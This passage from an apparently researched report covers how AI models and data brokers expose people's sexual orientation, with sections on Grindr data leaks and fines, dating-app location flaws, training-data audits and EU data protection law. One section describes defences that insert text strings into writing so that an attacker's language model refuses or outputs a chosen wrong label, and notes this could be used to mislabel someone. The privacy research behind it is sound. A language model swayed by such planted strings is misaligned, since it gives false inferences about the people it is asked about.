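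Of the 2,325 guesses, 32 (1.4 percent) concerned sexual orientation. One was that the participant "or someone close to you" belonged to the LGBTQ+ community, which the model based on the dating app Grindr appearing in the contacts. In another case, the model cited a neighbourhood's reputation for diversity as evidence that the user might be involved in that community, which is only a stereotype about an address.

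The researchers give no accuracy figure for the 32 guesses. They report only the correlation between accuracy ratings and participants' comfort, which for this category was weak and could easily be due to chance. The overall accuracy of 48.8 percent can't be applied to these guesses, because accuracy varied with the evidence, from 62 percent when the model cited telephone area codes to 54 percent when it cited contacts. The questionnaire also didn't ask participants about their own sexual orientation, so nobody knows how many gay participants the system missed. The 1.4 percent is how often the subject came up, not a detection rate.

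Other guesses concerned identities that are dangerous to have in some countries. The model made 104 guesses about religion, including one that linked a participant to the Jewish community because of Jewish-sounding names and organisations in their contacts. Another participant's contacts included immigration lawyers, so the model concluded that the participant or someone close to them had dealt with immigration problems.

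Of all guesses, 23.9 percent took the form "you or someone close to you". Such a guess is easy to rate as accurate because many Americans have a gay friend or relative. A stranger would learn very little from it, but a hostile father who knows who is close to the phone's owner may be able to work out whom it describes.

These guesses also involve people who never installed the app. Radway and colleagues noticed that people often use the "organisation" field of a contact to note where they met someone, such as on a dating app. A man's name may appear beside that of a gay dating app on the phone of someone he met once, and any app with access to those contacts can read the entry. An app's owner could compare the contacts of thousands of users without seizing any phones, whereas police in Senegal needed one man's phone to get to the next.

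### Volunteers and people in hiding

Like the face software, the Facebook and Friendster models were trained on people who had stated publicly whom they wanted to date. Sarigol and colleagues hid some answers at random, but people who keep their orientation secret are not a random sample. They may avoid gay friends online, keep a second account or click "like" on what they think a straight person would.

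A classifier can lose much of its accuracy when it is applied to people unlike those it was trained on. The systematic review describes a study by Cohen and Ruths, who inferred the politics of three groups on Twitter. Their accuracy was 91 percent for politicians, 84 percent for users who stated their politics and 68 percent for users who merely mentioned politics often. When they trained a classifier on politicians and applied it to the last group, accuracy fell to 11 percent. Accuracy might drop similarly if a model trained on openly gay Facebook users were applied to men who hide that they are gay, although none of these experiments tested it.

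Cultural signals of sexual orientation don't transfer well between countries. Liking the musical *Wicked* on Facebook was a good predictor that an American man was gay in the early 2010s, but it would be a poor one in Dakar today. Friendships may be a more consistent signal, since people everywhere befriend people like themselves, but they only help where some people are open about their orientation. In a country where almost nobody is, there are few known cases to learn from.

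The phone study has a similar limit. Its participants lived in a country where same-sex relations are legal. About half of the eligible people the researchers approached did not take part, and those with the most to hide were probably overrepresented in that half. Participants could also choose to share only some of their contacts and photos. The final group scored about the same as participants in earlier studies on a standard measure of privacy concern, which suggests that the group was not unusually careless, but the measure doesn't show whether anyone in it was hiding their orientation.

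Guesses from public traces are probably less accurate for people in hiding than the published scores suggest. Private messages often make guessing unnecessary, as the arrests in Senegal showed, but the app in the phone study read only a few that appeared in screenshots.

### Rewriting text before posting

Defences against language models mostly try to change a text before anyone else sees it. Staab and colleagues used a commercial Microsoft tool to detect names, places, dates, ages and similar details, then replaced everything it found with asterisks and also removed words such as "husband". GPT-4 still inferred location correctly about 55 percent of the time, down from about 86 percent, even though the tool was supposed to have removed every mention of a place.

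The tool worked best where people had stated a fact outright. The model's accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the easiest cases, but by only 8 on the hardest, where human readers had needed to reason or look things up. The text still contained local slang and habits that the model could use.

*QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), a test collection of 5,000 messages, addresses clues that are harmless alone but revealing together. In one example, a guest asks a host for a fridge that stays cold, a juice box by the bed and a list of the carbohydrates in each meal, which together suggest diabetes. Existing privacy tools did badly on such messages, and human reviewers rarely spotted the combinations without help. The same problem applies to sexual orientation, although that trait isn't among the eight covered.

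Large commercial models did much better than models small enough to run on the sender's own device. But checking a message with a commercial model means sending it to a company first, which some people want to avoid. After special training, a small model beat the best commercial one, so private checking may be possible. However, the training and test messages came from the same automated process, and real letters may be harder to check.

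Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) combine two defences in *Stop Tracking Me!*. In the first, one model guesses a trait as an attacker would, generating step-by-step reasoning, and another rewrites the passages on which the guess depends. The second leaves the wording unchanged and adds a short string of text that makes the attacker's model refuse to answer. On open models, the combination cut the accuracy of guesses from around 50 percent to below 5 percent.

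Much of that protection depends on the added string, which removes no information. An attacker who notices the string can delete it, and a human reader can ignore it. Designing it also requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so Yan and colleagues could use only the rewriting on closed commercial models. They report that rewriting alone still beat earlier methods, but they acknowledge that when a trait has only a few possible values, such as gender, a model can still guess it from heavily edited text and will often be right.

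For models that rarely refuse, the researchers offer a string that steers the guess towards a chosen wrong answer. A gay man could add such a string to his text to make a model label him straight. Someone else could also add one to a straight man's text to make a model label him gay.

None of these methods protects someone whose friends reveal the information. Radway and colleagues instead suggest that permission requests explain what an app could infer from the data, and that phones log which photos an app opened and warn their owners about sensitive new ones. Seeing the guesses made participants less willing to share each of the four kinds of data, and 52 percent said they would change how they grant permissions, though the study did not follow up on whether they did. Willingness fell most for photos and least for contacts, which people had already been reluctant to share. Contacts also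 expose others most directly, and a warning about them relies on one person to protect people who may never learn that they were at risk.

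## What dating apps, advertisers and venues were found to hold

Users of gay dating apps disclose their sexual orientation by signing up, so the companies do not have to infer it, as the software in the prediction experiments did. The companies also hold users' photographs, records of their movements and often their HIV status. Researchers, journalists and regulators have examined how these companies and the advertising firms they deal with handled this data. Most of the evidence concerns Grindr, a location-based app for gay, bisexual, transgender and queer people.

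### HIV status sent to two software companies

Grindr users can state their HIV status and last test date on their profiles. In April 2018 Antoine Pultier, a researcher at the Norwegian institute SINTEF, found that the app was also sending this information to Apptimize and Localytics, two companies that help developers improve their apps. According to Privacy International's *Grindr shares location data and HIV status with third parties*, the companies also received users' GPS position, phone ID and email address. KFF Health News' *Popular Gay Dating App Grindr Is Disclosing Its Users’ HIV Status* quotes Pultier as saying the main problem was that each user's HIV status was linked to all their other information.

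Grindr replied that it paid the two companies for a service that thousands of other apps used. It told users in its privacy policy that stating their HIV status was optional. Other users could read the field, but a man who shares his HIV status with men nearby so that they can decide whether to sleep with him has not agreed to let two companies he has never heard of store it with his email address. Such a file is also much easier to search than profiles that must be opened one at a time.

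Grindr could only send the HIV status of users who had filled in that field, so Privacy International's figure of 3.6 million users is too high. That was roughly the number of people who used the app each day.

SINTEF also found that Grindr sent advertising companies users' precise locations, sexuality, relationship status, ethnicity and "tribe", a label for the type or scene a user identifies with. It sent some of this data unencrypted, so whoever ran a café's wifi could have read it.

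Grindr stopped sending HIV data to the two companies in 2018, after the finding became public. On 2 September 2026, it agreed to pay £26 million to settle a UK group claim over its practices before 2020. *Grindr Settles UK Data Privacy Claims for £26m* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the claim covered HIV status, test dates and the use of PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. The claimants' law firm represents about 12,000 people, so equal shares would be roughly £2,170 each. Grindr admitted no liability and still disputes the allegations, which concern the period when Kunlun, a Chinese company, owned it. Because the parties settled, no British court examined which companies received which data. The best evidence is still SINTEF's record of the app's traffic and Grindr's 2018 admission.

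### How an advertisement reveals the app

Apps often sell advertising space by auction in the fraction of a second before a screen loads, a process known as real-time bidding. The app sends a request to a platform that works for it, and the platform passes the request to companies that bid on behalf of advertisers. The request can include the app's name and the phone's location, IP address and advertising ID, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in other apps. Companies receive the request even if they lose the auction.

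Having Grindr on a phone strongly suggests the user's sexual orientation, and inferring it doesn't require the statistical analysis used in the Facebook and face studies. A journalist or a curious straight man may also have the app, but someone hostile who sees the data is unlikely to consider that.

The Norwegian Consumer Council, a public body, paid the security firm mnemonic to record what popular apps sent from a phone. In January 2020 the council and noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, filed complaints against Grindr and five advertising companies. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority fined Grindr 65 million kroner in December 2021. It had first proposed 100 million but lowered the fine because Grindr had cooperated and fixed its consent system, according to ITPro's *Grindr given €6.5 million GDPR fine for selling special category user data*.

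The fine covered the period from 20 July 2018, when the EU's data protection law took effect in Norway, to 7 April 2020. PPC Land, a news site on the advertising industry, reports that during this time Grindr gave advertising partners an app ID showing that a person was using Grindr. The authority treated the use of Grindr alone as data about the person's sexual orientation or sex life.

Grindr challenged the fine before the Privacy Appeals Board, the Oslo District Court and the Borgarting Court of Appeal, and lost each time. The Court of Appeal, which ruled on 21 October 2025, also found Grindr's assurance that it did not sell personal information to third parties for advertising "clearly misleading", according to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Grindr loses appeal* (2025). Grindr did not take the case further, according to the law firm CMS's overview, *GDPR Enforcement in Norway* (2026).

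### The fine on Xandr

In October 2026 the Norwegian authority also fined one of the recipients of Grindr's data, an advertising company called Xandr that Microsoft had bought in 2022. The fine of 92 million kroner (about €8.5 million) is the highest for data protection in Norway's history. In ad auctions, Xandr both sold space for apps and bought it for advertisers.

*Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Xandr argued it had merely followed Grindr's instructions and that obtaining consent was Grindr's job. Norway's data protection authority answered that Xandr had made its own decisions about the data and profited from it, and could not sign away its legal duties in a contract. The European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* reports that Xandr had relied on the consent Grindr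 collected, which was invalid. The authority held that each company involved must check for itself that users have consented and that their consent covers what that company does with the data.

This matters for users because many companies receive such requests, and if only the app were responsible, each of them could say it had trusted the app. Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad, the Consumer Council's director of digital policy, said in Kaldestad (2026), *Microsoft company fined 8,5 million euros following complaint*, that Grindr's users would not even have known that Xandr existed, so they could hardly have understood what it did with their data.

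The authority considered it proven that Xandr had processed at least the fact that someone was using Grindr, their advertising ID and their IP address. That list is much shorter than SINTEF's. The technical evidence came from mnemonic's tests in the second half of 2019. Such tests record only what leaves a phone, so investigators have to use a company's own records to reconstruct what it did with the data afterwards. The authority found that Xandr had deleted documentation about its handling of Grindr users' data while it knew it was under investigation. Dachwitz (2026), in *Sensible Grindr-Daten*, reports that Xandr had passed the data to many other advertising firms, and it will be hard to find out what each of them kept.

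The case also shows how slow this kind of enforcement is. The complaint reached the authority in January 2020, and the decision came almost seven years later. The authority based the fine on Xandr's revenue rather than Microsoft's, which capped it at €20 million. Chen (2026), in *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million*, notes that Xandr had three weeks to appeal. Norwegian fines go to the state treasury, so users whose data Xandr handled in 2019 will receive none of the money, unlike the British claimants.

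Myrstad warned that information about sexual orientation can in the worst case lead to persecution. The Norwegian authority did not have to show that anyone had been persecuted, because processing the data without valid consent was itself the offence. Both fines are therefore strong evidence that advertising companies received the data, but they don't establish who might have used it against a particular man.

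### Hidden distances that still gave people away

Grindr and similar apps show users who is nearby, and for years they displayed the distance as a number. In 2014, after reports that police in Egypt might be using the app to find gay men, Grindr hid the number by default in several countries with laws against homosexuality. Users elsewhere could hide it themselves.

Two years later Nguyen Phong Hoang and his colleagues at Kyoto University showed that this was not enough. They could locate people using Grindr, Jack'd and Hornet even when those people had hidden their distance. Hornet had also tried to blur its distances, which made this harder but did not prevent it. The weakness was in the basic design, because an app that lists strangers in order of distance has to use their real positions, and whatever it displays reveals something about those positions even when the distances are hidden.

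Dating apps changed how they handled location, but tests kept finding ways to locate their users. In 2019 the British security company Pen Test Partners located users of Grindr and two other gay dating apps, Romeo and Recon. Recon then began rounding positions to a grid. In 2024 researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium tested 15 dating apps, most of them for the general public, and could find users' near-exact positions in six, including Grindr. These apps no longer showed exact distances on profiles but still used exact positions for a filter that lets users search within a chosen radius. Most of the six rounded their positions after the researchers contacted them. For Grindr, the resulting positions were accurate to about 110 metres, which is enough to identify a farmhouse but seldom a flat in a city.

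Rounding users' positions protects them better than hiding distances, because the app discards the precise location before it calculates anything, so no list or filter can reveal it. How coarse the grid needs to be depends on where the user lives. A square kilometre of Cairo contains thousands of people, while the same area in the countryside may contain one household. Coarser positions also make the app less useful, and Grindr has defended showing distances because many users want to know who is close by. An app could use a fine grid in Amsterdam and a very coarse one where the law punishes its users.

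None of this helps against a police officer with a false profile, since the user agrees to meet him.

These tests are good evidence of a flaw, because researchers demonstrated it on working apps. They don't show how often anyone exploited it. Someone who used it to locate a user would have looked to the company much like anyone else browsing the app.

### A broker's files

In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused the data broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel of selling sensitive location data without making sure people had consented. Gravy claimed to collect more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion mobile devices. The commission alleged that Gravy drew virtual boundaries around places and sold lists of people who had attended places of worship or events connected with medical conditions, as well as lists linking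 individuals to other sensitive characteristics.

The method can reveal any identity that is linked to visiting particular places, such as a mosque, a gay bar or an HIV clinic. Unlike a dating app's data, it also covers people who have never told a company anything about themselves.

An order that became final in January 2025 bars the two companies from selling or using sensitive location data except in limited circumstances, including national security and law enforcement. These exceptions matter because Venntel's customers included US government agencies. Such an order leaves the main risk in place when the threat comes from the state.

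The order came too late to protect data Gravy already held. That month, a hacker published a sample of files stolen from the company. Security researchers found tens of millions of location points in the sample, and the stolen files linked Gravy's data to thousands of apps, including Tinder and Grindr. Grindr said it had never worked with Gravy or given it any data. That may well be true, because a company with access to advertising auctions can collect the requests it receives without a contract with the app that sent them.

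Gravy did not necessarily know exactly where the users of every app named in the files were. Advertising companies sometimes estimate a phone's location from its IP address, which may identify only the city. Other locations come from the phone's GPS and can be accurate to a building.

The stolen files show that the data existed and that Gravy failed to keep it safe, but not who had bought it before the theft or what those buyers were looking for.

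### The priest whose phone data was bought

In July 2021 The Pillar, a news site that covers the Catholic Church, used commercially available app data to out a priest who was general secretary of the US bishops' conference. It reported that data from a phone it attributed to him showed Grindr use almost every day during parts of 2018, 2019 and 2020, as well as visits to gay bars. He resigned shortly before the article appeared.

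The data contained no name. Companies that sell such records often call them anonymous because the records identify a phone only by a code. But a location history usually identifies the phone's owner, because very few phones are at one man's home at night and at his office during the day.

The Pillar's editors argued that the conduct of a church official who had promised celibacy was of public interest, particularly since he was involved in the bishops' response to sexual abuse. Critics, many of them Catholics, objected to surveilling a man nobody had accused of a crime. The critics have the better case, because the records could show that a phone had opened an app and been in certain places, but not what the priest had done there. The Pillar also found no evidence that he had been in contact with minors. The editors' argument would also justify buying anyone's location history on the chance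 of finding something.

Heise's *Data protection*, a report on the first Norwegian court ruling against Grindr, mentions a US organisation that wanted to use the app's data to report gay priests to the Church. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that a group in Denver had spent at least $4 million on data from dating apps and shared its findings with bishops. Any priests passed over because of those findings may never have learned why.

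Nobody in these cases had to seize a phone, obtain a warrant or break into a computer, and a buyer of advertising data can start with thousands of phones at once. The cases from Senegal, Egypt and Russia give no sign that police in criminalising countries also buy such data, but any that did would have good reason to hide it.

The priest's case became public because The Pillar wanted readers to know what it had found. If an employer bought the same records and used them to decide against renewing someone's contract, there would be almost no trace, and the employee would have no evidence to take to court. Published cases are therefore probably a small and unusual part of the total, though nobody can say how small.

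Users can reduce the data sent in ad requests by denying the app access to their location, or by deleting the phone's advertising ID if the settings allow it. Neither step removes the IP address or the app's name from the requests. An app can do more by leaving these details out of its requests, or by selling ads directly to advertisers who accept learning nothing about individual viewers.

### Identity scanners at gay bars

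People who avoid dating apps may still leave a record when they enter a bar. *Why Are Gay Bars Building Databases of Their Patrons?* (Mullin, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, discusses several bars in the Castro, San Francisco's historic gay district, that use PatronScan. The system checks identity documents and photographs people as they come in. Much of the public alarm was about whether it uses those photographs for facial recognition, but Mullin argues that there is also a broader privacy concern.

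Bars must keep out minors, and an ID scanner may detect a forged licence that a tired doorman would accept. PatronScan also lets venues flag customers who have caused trouble and warn other venues about them. Gay bars have an additional reason to want this, because some people come to attack their customers.

An ID scan at a gay bar can create a more dangerous record than a dating app does. A man can use Grindr under a nickname, but his driving licence contains his legal name, date of birth and usually his home address, and the scanner adds where he was and when. The record doesn't prove that he is gay, since plenty of people go to gay bars with friends, but the German pink lists showed that police can use a list of suspects before they can prove anything.

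If the Moscow clubs that police raided in late 2023 had kept ID scans, police could have obtained the names of everyone who had visited in the previous weeks. Nothing comparable has happened in San Francisco, where the evidence shows only that data was collected. But visitors come from countries where the risk is greater, and the company that holds the records must respond to valid court orders.

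A doorman who looks at a licence and hands it back creates no record. If a bar wants a machine to check for forgeries, the machine can report whether the document is genuine and the holder is old enough, then erase everything else it scanned. The bar only needs to keep records of people it has banned, under a rule that deletes each record after a fixed time.

### Names and labels in training data

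Information on a public web page can end up in the datasets that companies and researchers use to train AI models. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined one of the largest public ones, DataComp CommonPool, which contains 12.8 billion captioned images taken from copies of the web made between 2014 and 2022. The researchers found people's full names beside their sexual orientation, religion or race, as well as passport and credit card numbers. They estimate that at least 136,000 of the images show someone's CV, which may reveal sexual orientation by, for example, listing volunteer work at a Pride festival.

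Some of the people named will have come out publicly, for example in an activist's biography on a campaign website. Others had no say, because people often upload pages about someone else. A future collection could include the Senegalese newspaper articles that named arrested men and disclosed their HIV status.

The curators wrote that the collection very probably contained sensitive data, and they supplied software that blurs faces by default when someone downloads the images. Hong and colleagues estimate that the software misses at least 100 million real faces. Users can also switch the blurring off, and the file that specifies where to blur shows them where the faces are. Blurring faces does not remove names from the captions.

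When Hong and colleagues wrote, people had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024. Companies often do not disclose their training data, so it is unclear whether any well-known commercial model was trained on CommonPool. It overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, an earlier collection that the developers of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion used for their image generators.

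The audit by Hong and colleagues is evidence of what the collection contains, not of what a model trained on it will repeat. Researchers have extracted memorised passages from ChatGPT, including personal details, but Hong and colleagues point out that a detail's presence in the training data does not guarantee that anyone can extract it. Someone who wanted to find named gay people could search the captions directly, without using a model.

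Removing an entry is difficult. The platform that hosts the collection offers a tool for finding and deleting one's own data, but people first have to know or suspect that they are in it. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal, a LAION team member replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. That is partly right, since both collections store links to pictures rather than the pictures themselves, and once a website deletes a photograph, later users can't download it from there. But the collection itself stores the caption, so a person's name and the label next to it remain after the original page is gone.

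## How data protection law treats collected and inferred identity

Norway could fine Grindr and Xandr because European law gives data about sexual orientation special protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person. Article 9 forbids anyone to collect, store, share or otherwise process special category data unless one of ten exceptions applies. Special category data means data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership; data about health, sex life or sexual orientation; genetic data; and biometric data used to identify someone.

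The regulation does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so a teenager has no claim under it against a brother who reads their messages.

### The exceptions to the ban

The best-known exception is explicit consent, which a person must give for a stated purpose and may withdraw at any time. A sexual health clinic usually doesn't need it, because another exception lets staff who are bound by professional secrecy process what they need for treatment. Employers may process special category data where employment law requires it. There is an exception for legal claims, and there are others for public health, research and "substantial public interest", which generally depend on a law that sets safeguards. A company may also use information that a person has "manifestly made public".

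A company that relies on an Article 9 exception also needs a legal basis under Article 6, such as a contract or a "legitimate interest", which means a business purpose that outweighs the interests of the people the data describes.

Article 9 of the GDPR does not list gender identity. Records of a gender transition will often count as health data, but an old certificate showing a former first name fits that category less clearly. Transgender people have had some success with other parts of the regulation. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a French railway company did not need to know whether a customer was "Monsieur" or "Madame" to sell a ticket. Two months later it ruled that Hungary had to correct the gender recorded for a transgender refugee without demanding proof of surgery.

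### When a partner's name is enough

Article 9 covers data "revealing" someone's religion or politics but data "concerning" their sexual orientation. One could read "concerning" as requiring a closer link, so that the article would cover a form on which a man ticked "gay" but not his husband's name.

The Court of Justice rejected that reading on 1 August 2022, in case C-184/20. The director of a publicly funded environmental organisation in Lithuania had not filed a declaration of private interests, part of which an ethics commission would have published online. The declaration had to name the director's spouse or partner. Without relying on the director's actual sexual orientation, the Court held that publishing data from which readers could indirectly deduce someone's sexual orientation counts as processing special category data. It reasoned that a narrower reading would protect some kinds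 of sensitive data less than others, and that the GDPR defines health data as data that reveals something about a person's health.

A year later, in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court applied the same idea to online tracking. Data about visits to certain websites and apps can fall under Article 9 even if the resulting inference is wrong or the company did not intend to make it. Under that reasoning, a heterosexual man whom an advertising company labels "probably gay" has the same protection as a gay man with the same label. In 2024 the Court also treated customers' orders from an online pharmacy as health data, even though the medicine was probably, but not certainly, for the person who ordered it.

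The difficulty is how far this rule extends. If a husband's name is special category data, so is a wife's, since it suggests that a man is heterosexual, and almost every personnel file contains an emergency contact. Regulators do not pursue payroll offices over this, so in practice they decide when to enforce the rule, which is uncomfortable for companies trying to obey it. But a rule limited to explicit records of orientation would leave out most of the data that endangers people. Researchers predicted orientation from likes for Britney Spears, and the police in Kaolack read messages; neither used a field labelled "sexual orientation". A sensible limit would be to cover data only when whoever might receive it could deduce orientation reasonably easily, as people plainly can when it is published on the open web.

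### What one public remark allows

Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb, received advertisements aimed at gay people and invitations to events for them, although he had not stated his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile. According to the facts before the Court, the advertisements came from an analysis of his interests rather than directly from his orientation. In 2019 he mentioned that he was gay while criticising how Facebook handled data at a public panel discussion in Vienna, and a recording went online.

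Max Schrems, who had sued Meta over its use of his data, mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, so Meta could argue that he had made it public. In October 2024, in case C-446/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that the remark might have made his orientation "manifestly public", and left that question to the Austrian courts. Even so, the Court held that the remark did not allow Meta to process other data about his orientation, gathered from outside websites and apps, to show him personalised advertising. It also held that a social network may not use all the personal data it has for advertising without limits on time or type of data.

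The ruling protects people who are open in one setting and discreet in another, as many gay people are. A woman who speaks at a Pride event has not given a data broker permission to buy her location history. The ruling gives much less protection to what she says at the event, which a company may be able to use if it meets the GDPR's other conditions.

### The ban on sorting people by their bodies

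The EU's AI Act adds a ban to these rules. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists biometric categorisation "to deduce certain protected characteristics" among nine prohibited practices. Since February 2025, companies may not sell or use systems that categorise individual people by their biometric data, such as their face or voice, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban applies even if people consent, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

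A company that ran the Stanford face classifier on passport photographs would break this rule however badly the classifier worked. But the ban is narrow in several ways:

- Software that infers orientation from likes, friends, text or location is outside it, because those are not biometric data. The GDPR still applies.
- Gender identity, health and disability are not on the list.
- The Act exempts systems that people develop and use solely for scientific research, so researchers could repeat the Stanford study without breaking the ban, though they would still need an exception under Article 9.
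- It does not stop a European company from selling such a system to a police force outside the EU. For gay people in criminalising countries, this is probably the most serious gap.

The Act also permits the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The Act's introductory remarks suggest that the last phrase does not exempt police from the whole ban, although it might seem to when read alone. Their examples include sorting images by hair or eye colour, which police can use to look for a suspect.

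Identifying people can reveal the same thing as categorising them, but the law treats the two differently. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned events such as Budapest Pride and allowed police to identify participants with facial recognition. A list of participants would have been a strong proxy for sexual orientation, but software that only matches names to faces does not infer orientation, so the ban on categorisation does not cover it. Separate rules govern facial recognition by police. The march went ahead that June, and the police later said they would not penalise those who took part.

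### Sensitive data for detecting bias

The AI Act also makes room for developers who need data on sexual orientation to test their software for unequal treatment, since consent from a large enough sample can be hard to get. Article 10(5) of the original Act let providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, process special category data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to meet six conditions:

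1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical limits restrict reuse, and the provider applies up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
3. Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
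6. The provider records why the processing was strictly necessary.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving this rule to a new Article 4a and extending it to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, not just develop it. It also proposed replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary". The data protection authorities asked for strict limits, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The law firm Legance (2026) reported in May that negotiators had kept the "strictly necessary" standard. Parliament approved the amendments in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Member states adopted them on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*).

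The main change is the wider scope. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, welcomes it because bias also occurs outside high-risk systems, and considers strict necessity a sufficient check. A hospital that buys software to rank patients by urgency can now rely on the rule to test it, which previously only the software's provider could do. A hospital that wants to compare waiting times without using AI needs another exception.

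The rule permits such testing, but patients still have to decide whether to answer. The condition against sharing protects them but makes it difficult for an outside auditor to check the hospital's results. Critics worry mainly about inference. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification*, a position paper from a network of European digital rights groups, warns that a rule meant as a safeguard gives companies a reason to collect or infer sensitive traits. Inferred labels are also poor for measuring bias because they miss some gay users and wrongly include other people, so a company that creates them adds to the risk without learning much about how gay users fare.

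### The reform that nearly removed inferred data

The amendments to the AI Act were half of the "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify EU digital law. The other half would change the GDPR and is still under negotiation. A draft that leaked in November 2025 would have limited special category data to information that "directly reveals" a trait. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that the draft would have kept special category protection for a statement such as "I am Muslim" but removed it for patterns such as visits to a health clinic.

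For sexual orientation, the change would have undone most of the Lithuanian ruling. The name of a man's husband or a record of his visits to a gay bar would have become ordinary personal data, which a company can often process without consent if it shows a legitimate interest. A clinic form with "gay" ticked on it would have kept its protection, but an advertiser with the other data would have little need for the form.

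The Commission dropped this change from the proposal it published on 19 November. Anu Talus, who chairs the EU's board of national data protection authorities, said the next day that she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). The argument has since moved to AI training.

### Sensitive data in AI training

Training sets drawn from the open web, such as CommonPool, mix sensitive data with other data. In the 2023 Meta case, the Court held that when a company collects both together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban on processing sensitive data, unless an exception applies. Applied strictly, this rule would make most web-scale training unlawful in the EU.

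The Commission therefore proposed an eleventh exception, Article 9(2)(k), for developing and operating AI. The European dentists' association CED (2026) quotes the text in its response. Developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting special category data and remove any they find. If removal would take "disproportionate effort", they could keep the data but would have to stop it from reaching outputs or third parties. A separate article, 88c, would confirm that AI training can rest on a legitimate interest.

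EU governments spent most of 2026 arguing about Article 88c and the sensitive-data exception. In April they rejected Article 88c in a draft (Agence Europe, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*). Another draft excluded what users type into a chatbot from the sensitive-data exception (Agence Europe, *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*). Denmark complained that so many changes left little real simplification for AI (Council of the EU, *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text*, 2026). Latvia, by contrast, objected to an exception for a single technology in its comments to the Council of the EU.

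The position member states agreed on 21 October 2026 restored the article on legitimate interest as Article 88bis, but it is stricter on sensitive data than that article might suggest. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that training sets may contain such data only incidentally and as a residue, never because a developer collected it on purpose. A company that finds it must delete it or, where that is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties. These rules could allow a general web crawl that happened to contain a blogger's coming-out post, but not a dataset built from the profiles of a gay dating site.

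Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Germany's stated objections included weak protection for trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment for the cookie rules, so it was not voting to protect sensitive data. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions cannot start before then.

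noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the agreement a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make almost any processing in the context of AI lawful automatically. That goes too far for special category data, because a legitimate interest satisfies only Article 6, and the company would still have to meet the conditions of the new exception. Cornelißen also notes that companies would still have to weigh their interest against people's rights, and that people could still object. noyb is on firmer ground when it says that the added safeguards mostly repeat duties companies already have.

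EDRi's more specific criticism is that the new exception depends on how hard sensitive data would be to remove, when Article 9 is about whether anyone should process it at all. A developer who gathers more data, or trains a model on it before checking, will find removal harder and so may gain a stronger claim to keep it. The member states' wording seems to address part of this by accepting only technical impossibility as an excuse, but the developer is still the one who knows what is possible.

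The data protection authorities took a position between the two camps. According to the slides cited above, they opposed a narrower definition of personal data in a joint opinion of February 2026 and saw no need for a special article on legitimate interest. They asked for the scope of the sensitive-data exception to be made clearer rather than for the exception to be removed. Member states followed them on the definition, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

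Supporters want legal certainty and lower costs. CERRE argues that uncertainty about legitimate interest has held back European AI developers, and White quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne saying the reform will "boost competitiveness and innovation". The industry association EAIF (2026) supports the exception but says its design is flawed, because a company can't remove sensitive data without detecting it, and detecting it is itself processing.

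To delete every passage that reveals someone's sexual orientation, a developer needs software that finds such passages, and the software's log would list people by name with their sexual orientation. Removing each passage as soon as it is flagged, without storing the result, would avoid most of that danger. Used this way, even software that misses half the passages is worth having, because it reduces what a model can memorise.

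### Data protection where the police are the threat

All these rules depend on enforcement by a state that wants to protect the people the data describes. Many countries that criminalise same-sex acts have data protection laws with wording similar to Europe's.

Senegal's 2008 data protection law bans processing data that reveals a person's sex life, health or religion, and a national commission supervises compliance. One exception applies once a criminal investigation is open. The police in Yeumbeul who read four people's messages could therefore have relied on this exception, although the law would have forbidden a company to collect the same information.

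Uganda's Data Protection and Privacy Act of 2019 restricts the collection of data about a person's "sexual life". But officials do not need consent to process personal data to prevent, detect, investigate, prosecute or punish an offence. A defence lawyer could argue that the stricter rule on sexual life still binds the police, but few judges are likely to accept this argument because Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 makes same-sex relations a serious crime. The 2023 Act also required people to report suspected offences, which could have turned a confidential conversation into a police matter. The Constitutional Court struck down this duty in April 2024, after about ten months.

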